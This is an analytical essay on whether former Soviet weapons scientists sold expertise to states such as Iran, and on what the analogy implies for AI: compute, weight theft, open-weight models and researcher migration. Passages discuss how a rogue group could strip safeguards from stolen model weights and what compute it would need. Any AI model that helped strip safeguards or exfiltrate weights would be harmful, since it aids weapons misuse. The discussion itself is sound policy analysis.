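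The weakest part of the case concerns a steel chamber for test explosions that Iran supposedly installed at its Parchin military complex in 2000. The Associated Press reported, citing diplomats, that Danilenko's son-in-law had told the IAEA that Danilenko supervised its construction. Kelley (2015) argues in *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin?* that the chamber never existed. He estimates that the vessel would have weighed 200 tonnes and the concrete around it 700 tonnes, so satellite images would have shown Iran removing them.

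When agency officials entered the building in September 2015, they found signs of recent renovation but no equipment. Kelley suspects the whole story came from a book about a project planned in Russia. The agency said Iran's extensive work at the site since 2012 had undermined its ability to verify what had been there.

If Kelley is right, Danilenko could still have helped with the explosives system, which did not depend on the chamber. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organization suited to coordinating work on a nuclear explosive device. This makes it more likely that someone in Iran wanted his weapons knowledge. There is good evidence that Danilenko, a former weapons scientist who was short of money, worked in Iran for about six years, but not that he knowingly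 helped Iran design a bomb.

### Short visits and staff sent by their employers

Schweitzer thought that Russian specialists were most likely to transfer information on short, officially approved trips, because they could keep their jobs and did not have to uproot their families. Longer contracts were also common. In 1996, 4,084 Russian researchers were working abroad on temporary assignments, and Schweitzer guessed that several hundred of them were in countries that worried the West. He did not say how many of these knew anything about weapons.

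The Moscow newspaper Kommersant reported that Anatoliy Makarov, the director of a Russian institute for plant diseases, led a delegation to Tehran in 1998 and gave the Iranians information about using plant pathogens to destroy crops. The report is more specific than most, but it is a single newspaper story, and it does not establish whether the information went beyond what a plant scientist could read in a journal.

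Some experts went abroad because their employers sent them. According to Parrish and Robinson, Russia's Federal Security Service admitted in July 1998 that two defense firms had sent employees to Iran on false papers to get around travel restrictions. The admission is strong evidence because it exposed a failure of Russia's own controls. However, the firms specialized in air-defense missiles, so the case may have had nothing to do with WMD.

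Parrish and Robinson also mention reports that Ukrainian missile experts had helped with a North Korean test launch in August 1998 and were helping China put several warheads on one missile. The first report came from unnamed Chinese sources and the second from unnamed Russian officials, so neither is a documented case without better evidence.

### Teaching foreign students

In July 1998 the Federal Security Service closed a program for Iranian students at Baltic State Technical University in St. Petersburg, citing national security. The United States had complained repeatedly that the students were learning missile technology. The closure does not show how much they had learned. Russia may have ended the program because the teaching was dangerous, because American complaints had become a nuisance, or for both reasons.

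Western sources also accused Bauman Moscow State Technical University of training Iranian missile specialists. Researchers from Parrish and Robinson's institute spoke to teachers there in September 1999 and found that they had a weak grasp of nonproliferation. A lecturer who does not realize that his course is sensitive is not selling secrets out of desperation, so an ISTC grant would probably not have stopped him from teaching it.

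Iran may also have sought such training from a weapons institute. The IAEA had information that in 1997 Iranian representatives asked an institute in a nuclear-weapon state for courses on neutron calculations and on how shock waves affect metals. The agency did not name the country, so it may not have been Russia. Iran said that nothing supported the claim.

### Advice from home and transfers the state allowed

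Issues in Science and Technology warned in 1999 that scientists might be "moonlighting by modem" for foreign weapons programs, or selling documents on how to produce biological weapons, but it named nobody who had done so. Remote work requires no visa, flight or absence from work, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none occurred.

Foreign buyers also approached scientists who were still in Russia. Physicists at several Moscow institutes told American journalists that representatives of Middle Eastern countries had asked them to do experiments without explaining why. The physicists said they had refused, although they were so poor that they were willing to repair video recorders for a living. They had an obvious reason to deny accepting such work, but their reports of being approached are believable.

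The Russian government was itself involved in some transfers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia as Rogue Proliferator* argues that Russia was spreading weapons technology as a matter of policy. In 1997 United Nations inspectors in Iraq found a document about negotiations with an official Russian delegation. The talks had ended in July 1995 with an agreement to sell Iraq a 5,000-liter fermentation vessel, though nobody knows whether Russia delivered it. Iraq said it would use the vessel to make animal feed, but it had earlier used a similar plant to produce anthrax and botulinum toxin.

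That sale involved equipment rather than expertise, but Schweitzer thought the security services might let scientists transfer sensitive information if officials in Moscow liked the price.

### Whether a grant would have prevented these cases

| Case | Who decided | Could a grant have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Makeyev engineers, 1992 or 1993 | The engineers | Possibly, but the ISTC made no grants until 1994 |
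| Domaradskij's offers, 1992 and 1993 | Domaradskij | Probably, but the ISTC did not include biologists until 1994 |
| Danilenko in Iran, from about 1996 | Danilenko | Possibly, if Ukraine's center had opened earlier and accepted him |
| Biologists who went to Iran, 1990s | The biologists | For some, though Iran offered far more money |
| Makarov's delegation, 1998 | An institute director | Only if donors made it a condition of funding his institute |
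| Air-defense staff in Iran, by 1998 | Their employers | Unlikely |
| Iranian students in St. Petersburg, until 1998 | The university | Unlikely |
| Fermentation vessel for Iraq, 1995 | The Russian government | No |

Redirection was best suited to the first three cases, in which the experts were looking for work, but the money came too late. Danilenko, whose company was in Kyiv, approached the Iranian embassy in mid-1995, and the science center in Kyiv did not approve its first projects until that December. The center wanted to support civilian work such as nanodiamond production, but it mostly paid teams at institutes, so a man with his own struggling company might not have qualified.

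The Iranian offers to biologists are a better test, because Iran made at least some of them while the ISTC was giving grants. American officials believed that scientists preferred a small grant to a large Iranian salary because they could stay at home. But the ISTC had reached few of these biologists. In 1996 only 4 percent of its projects involved former bioweapons specialists, and by 1998 the share of biologists had risen to about 15 percent. To tell whether the grants made a difference, one would need to know how many of the scientists who refused had a grant, and whether any of those who went to Iran did.

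Paying individual scientists could do little when an employer, a university or the state made the decision to share expertise. Parrish and Robinson note that the American programs did not appear to have targeted technical universities. Donors could pressure institutes by refusing to fund those with sensitive ties to Iran, but that is a different approach from relieving a scientist's poverty.

### What the small number of known cases means

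The number of known sales depends on four quantities:

known sales = experts × share who would sell without a program × share of those sales that the program fails to prevent × share of actual sales that become known

Only the number of known sales and rough estimates of the number of experts are available. Three very different sets of invented values for the other quantities would each produce six known sales.

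| Situation | Would sell without a program | Prevented | Actual sales | Become known | Known sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The programs worked | 60 | 80% | 12 | 50% | 6 |
| The threat was small | 12 | none | 12 | 50% | 6 |
| Most sales stayed secret | 60 | none | 60 | 10% | 6 |

Parrish and Robinson favor the first interpretation. They think the science centers and IPP are at least part of the reason no large-scale brain drain has been confirmed, though ISTC officials admitted to them that this was hard to prove. The best evidence for their view is that most known cases came from places the grants had not reached. The Makeyev engineers and Domaradskij acted before the ISTC had paid anyone. Later cases involved biologists and universities, which the programs had reached late or hardly at all. There is no comparable case involving staff of the nuclear design laboratories, which were among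 the leading recipients of ISTC money, and Danilenko had left his laboratory years before.

But those laboratories were also in closed cities, so the pattern could be due to guards rather than grants. It was police who stopped the Makeyev engineers.

One reason to think the threat was small is that the CIA already doubted most reported transfers before the ISTC had made any grants. A small threat would also explain the refusals. According to Schweitzer, scientists still at sensitive laboratories were loyal to Russia and their institutes, and few would respond to an unknown foreigner without official permission. Many Russians did not want to leave their families and friends for an unfamiliar culture, and biologists who hoped for a scientific career had little to gain in countries where their field was less advanced.

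Demand may also have been limited. Schweitzer pointed out that nearly all the countries of concern already had well-trained scientists, so most Russians with weapons experience would not have been worth recruiting. Nobody took up Domaradskij's offers, although he had directed a major bioweapons institute. But Schweitzer still saw some danger, because he thought these countries wanted specialists and engineers who could solve particular problems. Iran's offers suggest that it was prepared to pay such people well.

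The third possibility, that most sales stayed secret, is hard to dismiss because failed transfers are much easier to learn about than successful ones. Police announce arrests and scientists talk about offers they refused, but a scientist who accepted an offer has good reason to keep quiet. In 1993 Schweitzer came across a leaflet from a Hong Kong company that claimed to have files on hundreds of former Soviet missile and nuclear experts willing to work abroad. Six years later, he still did not know whether any of them had found jobs that way. Danilenko's name became widely known about 15 years after he went to Iran, and only because inspectors were already investigating the country.

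A new weapon may be the first visible sign that expertise has been transferred, and even that can be ambiguous. After North Korea tested long-range missiles in 2017, some observers concluded that it had obtained know-how for the Soviet-designed RD-250 engine from Ukraine. RussianSpaceWeb's *The RD-250 engine at the center of an international storm* calls the resemblance between the North Korean engine and the RD-250 superficial, and questions whether North Korea could have reproduced and redesigned such a complex engine.

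If thousands of weapons experts had moved to Iran or North Korea, though, their empty posts and absent families would have been hard to hide. The known cases are therefore good evidence against the mass exodus that the press predicted in 1992, but they cannot rule out a few dozen private arrangements. Some of those might have gone unnoticed because the buyer never managed to turn what he bought into a working weapon.

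## What an expert can pass on, in weapons and in AI

Selling expertise is dangerous only if the buyer can use what the expert brings. How much one person can bring depends largely on how much tacit knowledge, or skill learned by practice, the work requires. If a weapon requires a great deal of it, a government that hires one of the weapon's designers still has most of the work ahead.

### Copying a nuclear weapon

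In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons could be partly lost. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent the weapons rather than copy them. MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on interviews with American designers and on the histories of national programs. MacKenzie reprinted the article in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

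Building the bomb took far more people than the founders of Los Alamos expected. In May 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, wrote that "three experienced men" and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The laboratory's first plan, that fall, provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later about 3,000 technical staff worked there, many of them on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

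Even with computer programs of up to a million lines, designers in the late 1980s still relied on experience. One said the programs accounted for 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50 percent. A newcomer with the right background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to master the job. One designer had tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't. By the interviewees' estimates, the whole country had between 50 and 70 good designers.

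Several countries had help from an earlier program, and MacKenzie and Spinardi compared how long each took.

| Country | Years from start of program to first test | Help from an earlier program |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 4 | A detailed description and diagram of the American plutonium bomb |
| Britain | 5 | More than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 5 | A few physicists who had helped produce the American bomb material |
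| China | about 9 | Soviet training and equipment, and some shredded design documents |

The Soviet description came from Klaus Fuchs. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, later said that his people still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. When he asked for 70 people for the new laboratory at Arzamas-16, officials asked why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number.

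Britain's case is closer to the danger that redirection addressed, because Britain had people as well as documents. Its Los Alamos veterans, including Fuchs, wrote a working manual of the American bomb from memory. They could list the components and explain the principle, but they had not worked on every part of the project and knew little about handling plutonium metal. In 1944 British planners expected all atomic research to need fewer than 400 people. By the start of 1952 more than 5,000 worked on it, over 1,000 of them on the weapon.

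These times reflect more than the difficulty of design. Each country also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, which cost far more than designing the bomb. Britain also had less money than the United States, and its ministries were slow to release skilled staff. Still, the British case makes it hard to believe that one or two defectors could have given a poor country a bomb within a year or two.

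Iraq tried to get around the problem by buying specialized furnaces, presses and cameras from Western companies and obtaining computer programs relevant to weapons. Inspectors who examined the effort after the 1991 Gulf War found that its main weakness was a lack of skilled people. If they were right, foreign experts could have helped Iraq substantially, provided it could hire enough of them in the right fields.

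The interviews are weaker evidence than the histories. Some of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had reason to stress how much they learned from tests. Most had worked only on advanced weapons, which leave less room for error than crude ones. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the two sociologists conceded that people willing to take shortcuts might assemble a crude device reasonably quickly if they already had the nuclear material.

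An American experiment also suggests that the design is not the main obstacle to making a nuclear weapon. The Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they succeeded, though they did not have to build it, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts. A hired physicist supplies only one of the many things a weapons program needs. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, lists nuclear material, chemists, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, test sites and institutions able to manage a large construction project.

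### What a biological weapons team knows together

In biology, the Soviet Union struggled to transfer a weapon even between two of its own institutes. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, describes how a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The plant took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in the instructions until a team of the original designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment, staff and surroundings took three more years of tests, and the result still differed from the original.

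A foreign government with one defector would have had much less to work from than Stepnogorsk, which had the documents, the samples and a visiting team. But five years is a poor estimate for a terrorist group, because the plant was making a weapon for a superpower's army, and terrorists could do harm with a smaller amount of a cruder product.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the delays to where the knowledge resided. A scientist who leaves takes his own skill, including habits he may not know are important. But his team also knew things together that no member knew alone, and much of that knowledge is lost when the team splits up. The organization's routines also affected the results. By this account, a buyer would gain more from several people who had worked together than from the same number hired from different institutes. This makes it more worrying that the missile engineers from the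 Makeyev bureau tried to leave for North Korea as a group.

Secrecy makes all of this harder, because members of a group that hides from the police cannot talk freely and so learn from one another more slowly. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found that how work was organized and managed limited small programs as much as large ones. Her examples include South Africa's program and that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons.

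Her book, also titled *Barriers to Bioweapons*, draws on interviews with former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists. These scientists, like the nuclear designers, may overrate their own skill. The delay at Stepnogorsk is better evidence because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of their own work.

### Why a higher salary was not enough to cause a sale

If a team's knowledge is spread among its members, the senior scientist may not be the person a buyer most needs. This supports Parachini and colleagues' view that technicians and support staff mattered too, although redirection programs mostly looked for senior scientists.

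The RAND team also rejected a simple supply-and-demand model, in which underpaid scientists sell their expertise to rogue governments whenever the foreign salary is high enough. If that model were right, Russia in the 1990s would have seen many sales, because Iran was offering some biologists far more than a grant paid. Parachini and colleagues think barriers and disincentives kept the number of cases low.

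Police, distance and loyalty made it harder for Soviet weapons scientists to sell their expertise. Tacit knowledge also reduces demand, since a government that cannot build a team around a foreign expert has less reason to pay for one. Redirection mainly raised the scientists' incomes. If other barriers were already preventing most sales, the extra income would have prevented few more.

Governments that wanted nuclear weapons mostly trained their own people. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They sent their own scientists abroad, often for training in civilian nuclear energy, and brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory, and one later ran South Africa's atomic energy board. Carrigan complains that the West watched for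 scientists leaving Russia but overlooked the students arriving there. By 2003, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites.

Carrigan's pattern may leave out some cases, because a state that had secretly hired foreigners would also appear to have relied on its own people. Danilenko's years in Iran are a possible exception. Still, the pattern fits what MacKenzie and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley say about tacit knowledge. A country that needs hundreds of skilled people over many years cannot get them by recruiting a few desperate foreigners.

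Carrigan also gives an example of what one experienced person could add. Iranian centrifuges kept breaking apart at high speed, and the engineers did not know why. They eventually found that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced the machines. A foreigner who had done the work before could have told them to wear gloves, saving a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks. An expert only saves time for a program that will succeed anyway, and he may be worth nothing to one that lacks the material or the staff.

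### Five inputs to a dangerous AI model

Here, a dangerous AI model means one that could help a rogue actor make a biological weapon or attack the computers that run power grids and other vital systems. These are the main examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for American security policy. Developers need five things to make such a model, and a person can carry some of them much more easily than others.

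| Input | Can one person carry it? | How fast does it lose value? | Is it useful without the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Only a few chips | Over several years | Yes, with weights that anyone can download |
| Model weights | Yes, on a drive | Within months against rivals, but the model still works | Yes, with enough chips to run it |
| Data | Partly | Slowly for ordinary text, faster for special training tasks | Hardly |
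| Algorithmic insight | Yes, in the head | Within months, once others publish or rediscover it | No |
| Engineering skill | Yes, but only one person's share | Over a few years, as hardware and software change | No |

Compute means the specialized chips developers use to train and run models, and the computing done on them. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. They point out that the leading companies spend far more on compute than on researchers, and that the correlation between a model's compute and its test scores is over 95 percent. This correlation supports controls on chips, but it does not show how well an unskilled group would do with the same number of chips, because the developers it covers all had skilled staff.

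Training produces model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the bomb, and it still had to build everything he described. Someone who steals a copy of the weights gets the finished product, even without the skills needed to make it.

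Weights also lose value more slowly for a terrorist group than for a company. A company can't sell last year's model for long if its competitors have better ones. A terrorist group only needs a model that is good enough for its purpose, and one that could help it make a pathogen when it was stolen could still do so five years later.

The text used to train a large model may fill many drives, but much of it comes from the public internet. The specially prepared examples and exercises that developers use late in training are more valuable, and so is knowing which data to leave out. An employee could remember what to leave out or write it on a page. A small collection of data from a hazardous field might help a group adapt an existing model, but someone would still have to train the model on it.

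Algorithmic insights are ideas that let developers get more out of the same chips, such as a better model structure. They are the easiest input to pass on, because an expert can sometimes explain the main idea in a few sentences. They are also the most likely to become public, since other laboratories are working on the same problems and some publish their results.

In AI, the tacit knowledge is engineering skill. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI research as "atheoretical tinkering", in which developers often try things to see what works. People who have run large training jobs learn to tell a harmless irregularity from the start of a failure, much as bomb designers learned when to trust their computer programs. Knowledge is also divided among people, as it was at Los Alamos. Different people know how to prepare the data, keep the chips running and correct the model's behavior. A former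 employee brings his own part of that knowledge and some idea of the rest.

But an AI team can rebuild lost skill faster than a weapons team. It can run a small experiment in hours, keep an exact record and repeat it on another machine. A biologist who follows the same protocol in a new place can fail because the water or the fermenter is different, a problem with no equivalent in AI. An expert can also watch a distant AI team's work on a screen and correct it immediately. Tacit knowledge is therefore a weaker barrier in AI than in biology, and the shortage of chips accounts for more of the difficulty.

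### A former researcher with few chips

Suppose a rogue group hires someone who helped train a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, and that it has 64 advanced chips. Hendrycks and colleagues describe developers as using tens of thousands of chips for months. Take 30,000 chips for three months, or 90,000 chip-months. The time the group would need is:

years = 90,000 × extra compute its methods require ÷ (number of chips × 12)

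With the methods the researcher brings from his old employer, the group needs no extra compute, and the calculation gives 117 years. If the publicly known methods took three times as much compute, the group would need about 350 years without him. He would save it more than two centuries, but it would still be more than a century away from having a model.

The group could instead train a model that took one-hundredth of the compute, which would need about 14 months on the same chips. The researcher would be very useful for this, but the result would probably be worse than models that anyone can download. The group could also rent more chips from a cloud company, but it would need a lot of money and a way past the company's checks on its customers, and an AI expert is not especially helpful with either.

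### The same group with model weights

Suppose the group also has the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. If each of the group's 64 chips has 80 gigabytes of memory, together they hold about five terabytes, enough to run several copies. The group then only has to run the model and perhaps adapt it, which takes far less compute than training one from scratch.

How much the researcher adds then depends on where the weights came from. For an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, developers usually publish instructions and other users have written software to run it, so a competent programmer can manage without a frontier researcher. Stolen weights may work only with the developer's private software, so someone who knew that software could save the group weeks or months.

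The group might also want to change the model. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards and make the model more capable in harmful fields. Someone who has trained models would do this faster and with fewer mistakes. But the group would not need a famous scientist, because many people outside the leading companies know how to adapt a model.

When the risk is theft of a model's weights, an employee's access may matter more than his skill. A system administrator who can copy the files is a greater threat than a brilliant theorist who cannot. Parachini and colleagues make a similar point about support staff. But an employee loses his access when he leaves, while a weapons designer keeps his knowledge after he retires.

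### How *Superintelligence Strategy* deals with people

Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In their strategy, great powers deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. The strategy also includes three kinds of security to deal with rogue actors.

Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are. Sellers would need a license that names the recipient of each chip, inspectors would check that the chips were still in place, and the chips could report their location and stop working if someone moved them. AI security covers the models that companies offer to the public. Developers would train them to refuse dangerous requests, filter their inputs and outputs, and verify customers' identities before giving them access to sensitive abilities.

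Information security concerns people most directly. Hendrycks and colleagues consider both model weights and research ideas sensitive, and see insiders as well as hackers as threats. One of their examples is a researcher at an American company who visits a rival country, where officials press him to reveal secrets before they let him leave. Another is an employee who releases weights because he believes everyone should have access to the technology. Neither is short of money, unlike the Soviet scientists whom redirection was meant to help.

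They recommend limiting access to model weights to the staff who need it, vetting job applicants more thoroughly, and sharing information about dismissed employees judged to be high security risks. They advise against removing Chinese nationals, who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, because this would drive skilled people abroad. Sharing information about dismissed employees carries a similar risk, because a researcher whom no reputable company will hire resembles an unpaid weapons scientist more closely than almost anyone else in the field does.

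Hendrycks and colleagues also cite the Nunn–Lugar program, under which the United States helped the former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. They use it to argue that Washington should encourage China to guard its chips, as it once helped Russia guard enriched uranium and chemical weapons. Carrigan notes that the program also included projects to employ former weapons scientists, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not mention these. None of the measures they propose for compute, information or AI security is a payment to researchers. They do favor easier immigration for AI scientists, but their reason is to strengthen the American economy.

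This omission makes sense if chips and weights are the scarce inputs. But Hendrycks and colleagues do not compare the cost of guarding chips and weights with the cost of influencing the people who know how to use them, so their strategy is not evidence that payments would fail.

### The short lag of open-weight models

A former employee's technical knowledge is most valuable while it is ahead of what everyone else can get for free. Two organizations that follow AI progress, the research group Epoch AI in May 2026 and the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reported that open-weight models were only a short time behind the frontier. The expert's remaining lead is roughly:

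remaining lead = lag of open-weight models − time since he left − time the group needs to apply what he knows

As an invented example, suppose the lag is six months, he left two months ago, and the group needs five months to train a model with his methods. By the time it finishes, a better free model will have been available for a month. A Soviet bomb designer's knowledge stayed useful much longer because finished warheads were not freely available.

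The lag is in overall ability, and it could be longer in a particular dangerous field. For example, a developer that releases weights can leave hazardous biology out of the training data, and a group might then want an expert to restore that knowledge. The lag also depends on companies that own many chips and choose to give their models away, so it does not mean that a small group could catch up by itself.

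### Models as advisers to beginners

A rogue actor might also ask an AI model for help instead of hiring an expert. Until recently, whether this works in a biology laboratory was mostly speculation, because earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten or fewer participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a large randomized trial.

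Researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave one group access to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Participants worked independently on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results.

Four of the 77 participants with access to the models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the models' true effect could plausibly have been anything from lowering the completion rate by about nine percentage points to raising it by about six. The trial could therefore have missed a near doubling of a beginner's chances, but its results make it unlikely that models from mid-2025 could turn most beginners into capable virologists.

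More than nine in ten participants failed, whether or not they used a model, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument would predict. She says that even perfect instructions do not teach laboratory skills, and that a beginner cannot recognize the errors in imperfect ones. But models have improved considerably since mid-2025, and a rogue actor would not have to rely on beginners.

The trial is also weak evidence on whether models can replace a hired AI researcher. Much of a researcher's work is writing code, running it and reading the results, and a model can do part of that without anyone doing lab work. A group that wants to adapt an open-weight model can ask another model for help and find out within hours whether the advice worked. Models are therefore likely to make a hired AI researcher less valuable sooner than they do a hired biologist.

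### When a few people's know-how still matters

The group with 64 chips gained little from its researcher because it could not train a frontier model with or without him. But by the same calculation, a hostile state with 7,500 chips could repeat the training run in one year with his methods, and would need three years without them. He would save it two years, or the cost of another 15,000 chips. Smuggling that many chips is difficult and conspicuous, while a researcher can travel to the state or advise it from home.

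Even this state would find a free model more attractive if the open-weight lag stayed short. It would have reason to pay for expertise only if it wanted something free models lacked, such as strong abilities in a field their developers had deliberately left out. It would also need a team. Two or three people who had worked together on different parts of a training run could help it more than one celebrated scientist, for the reasons Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives about weapons laboratories.

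AI models may also make some experts more valuable. She thinks specialists can make better use of a model's advice than beginners can, although they still have to test it in the laboratory. If so, a rogue actor with a capable model would gain most by hiring an experienced biologist, so the person worth keeping away from such a group might never have worked in AI.

Successful controls on models could make AI experts much more valuable to rogue actors. Hendrycks and colleagues want an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match an expert virologist. If governments enforced such a ban and companies guarded their weights well, a rogue actor could no longer wait a few months for a free copy of such a model. It would have to train or adapt a dangerous model itself, and would need people who knew how.

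## Where AI researchers and their employers' secrets have gone

Unlike Soviet bomb designers, who worked in secret, many AI researchers publish under their own names and list their employers, so conference author lists show where they have moved. Court records describe some of the secrets that employees took when they left. These sources mostly cover moves to rival companies and to China, a rival great power. They are poorly suited to finding people who work for rogue actors, because such people would keep that work out of their publications.

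### How analysts count AI researchers

Several counts of AI researchers start from the papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, used this approach to learn where top researchers come from, where they work and what careers they follow, according to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. Analysts look up where each author earned a first degree, went to graduate school and now works. They treat the country of the first degree as the country of origin, so an American who went to college in Beijing would count as Chinese.

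Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, give MacroPolo's results for 2019 and 2022. The Economist applied the same method to a random sample of 600 papers, with almost 4,000 authors, from the 2025 conference. The think tank Carnegie China traced 10,280 of that year's authors, about 40 percent, according to InfoCom's Greek article *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026).

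| Conference year | Who counted | Working in China | Working in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MacroPolo | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | MacroPolo | 28% | 42% |
| 2022 | Carnegie China | 27% | 46% |
| 2025 | The Economist | 37% | 32% |
| 2025 | Carnegie China | 41% | 34% |

By these counts, China overtook the United States between 2022 and 2025. The exact shares are less certain, since the two figures for Americans in 2022 differ by four points. Co-authors also tend to work in the same country, which gives a sample of 600 papers a margin of error of roughly four points, so the two counts for 2025 could differ by chance alone.

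Other methods give very different rankings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts more AI talent in the United States than in any other country, while Digital Science, a data firm cited by The Economist, finds more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined. Stanford's database of authors and inventors has 220,520 people in the United States, followed by 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany, according to The Mainstream's *India ranks second in global AI talent pool*. China supplied half of the authors at NeurIPS, so a database that ranks it below Germany evidently misses most Chinese researchers.

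Rankings of institutions depend on how analysts count shared papers. The South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) explains that one widely circulated chart of a 2026 conference gave every institution full credit for each paper it appeared on, no matter how many others shared it. The chart's creator also made a second ranking that counted only first authors.

Conference counts also miss people who don't publish, including many at the most advanced companies. About 35 percent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree. The Economist found that only 15 percent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 model had any Chinese degree, though that list included marketing and design staff, which may explain part of the gap. A leaked list of researchers at Meta's new "superintelligence lab" described half of them as being from China, so the share at one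 company is evidently a poor guide to the share at another.

Engineers who keep thousands of chips running and system administrators with access to model weights may never write a conference paper. The counts are therefore weakest for some of the people a thief or rogue actor would most want to reach.

### Who left the United States and who stayed

Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 still did, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries. Despite several years of worsening relations between the two governments, the share who stayed was close to the historical rate for Chinese students with American doctorates, about 90 percent.

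The ten who went to China were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at technology giants and five became professors at top universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. The company releases the weights of its Kimi models, and American start-ups now build products on them. As with weapons scientists, a few departures can matter a great deal even when the average rate is low. But the United States can also use Yang's work, which would not have been true of a bomb designer's work in Iran.

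More recent figures suggest that departures have increased. InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026) reports that specialized recruiters counted more than 30 senior researchers who moved from the United States to China in about a year, up from single digits the year before. Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind to develop language models at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. Recruiters profit when the market looks lively, and nobody has published their full list. But The Economist found a similar trend among Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees. The share who had returned to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025.

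The 28 percent and the ten departures out of 100 are compatible. Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who already had positions in America in 2019, while The Economist's figure also includes people who finished their degrees later or studied elsewhere abroad. Established researchers may mostly be staying while new graduates increasingly go home.

A third figure seems to contradict both, probably because it leaves out Chinese researchers who returned. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports from the Carnegie China study that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had made the opposite journey. This ratio probably compares Chinese researchers in America with American researchers in China. By The Economist's figures, Chinese researchers who stayed abroad outnumber those who returned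 by less than three to one.

China's gains came mostly from people who studied there and stayed. In Carnegie China's sample, 57 percent of authors had taken their first degree in China, and 69 percent of those now worked there:

share of sample educated and working in China = 0.57 × 0.69 = 39%

Since 41 percent of the whole sample worked in China, at most about 2 percent, or roughly 200 people, could have come from anywhere else. The share of Chinese graduates who worked at home was 12 points lower in 2022, at 57 percent.

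Fewer researchers are also moving to the United States. Stanford reports that the number fell by 89 percent between 2017 and 2025, and by 80 percent in the last year alone, though the exact figures are doubtful because its coverage of China is incomplete. More researchers still enter the country than leave it, according to Fortune (2026). EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* notes that the conference data may not yet reflect the latest American visa restrictions and cuts in research funding, because many of the researchers it covers decided where to study years earlier.

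### Where DeepSeek's staff learned their trade

A rival power's most important AI experts may never have worked for anyone else. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that surprised its American competitors. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart then traced the careers of the people who wrote the company's main papers, using the institutions each author had listed over the years.

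Their first study covered five papers with 223 authors, and their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covered seven papers with 356 authors. They could establish affiliations for 271 people, of whom 145, or 53.5 percent, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

The true share could be anywhere from 41 percent, if none of the other 85 authors had always worked in China, to 65 percent, if all of them had. It is more likely to be above 53.5 percent than below it, because people without a traceable record are often young or new to research, and such people at a Chinese company have probably spent less time abroad.

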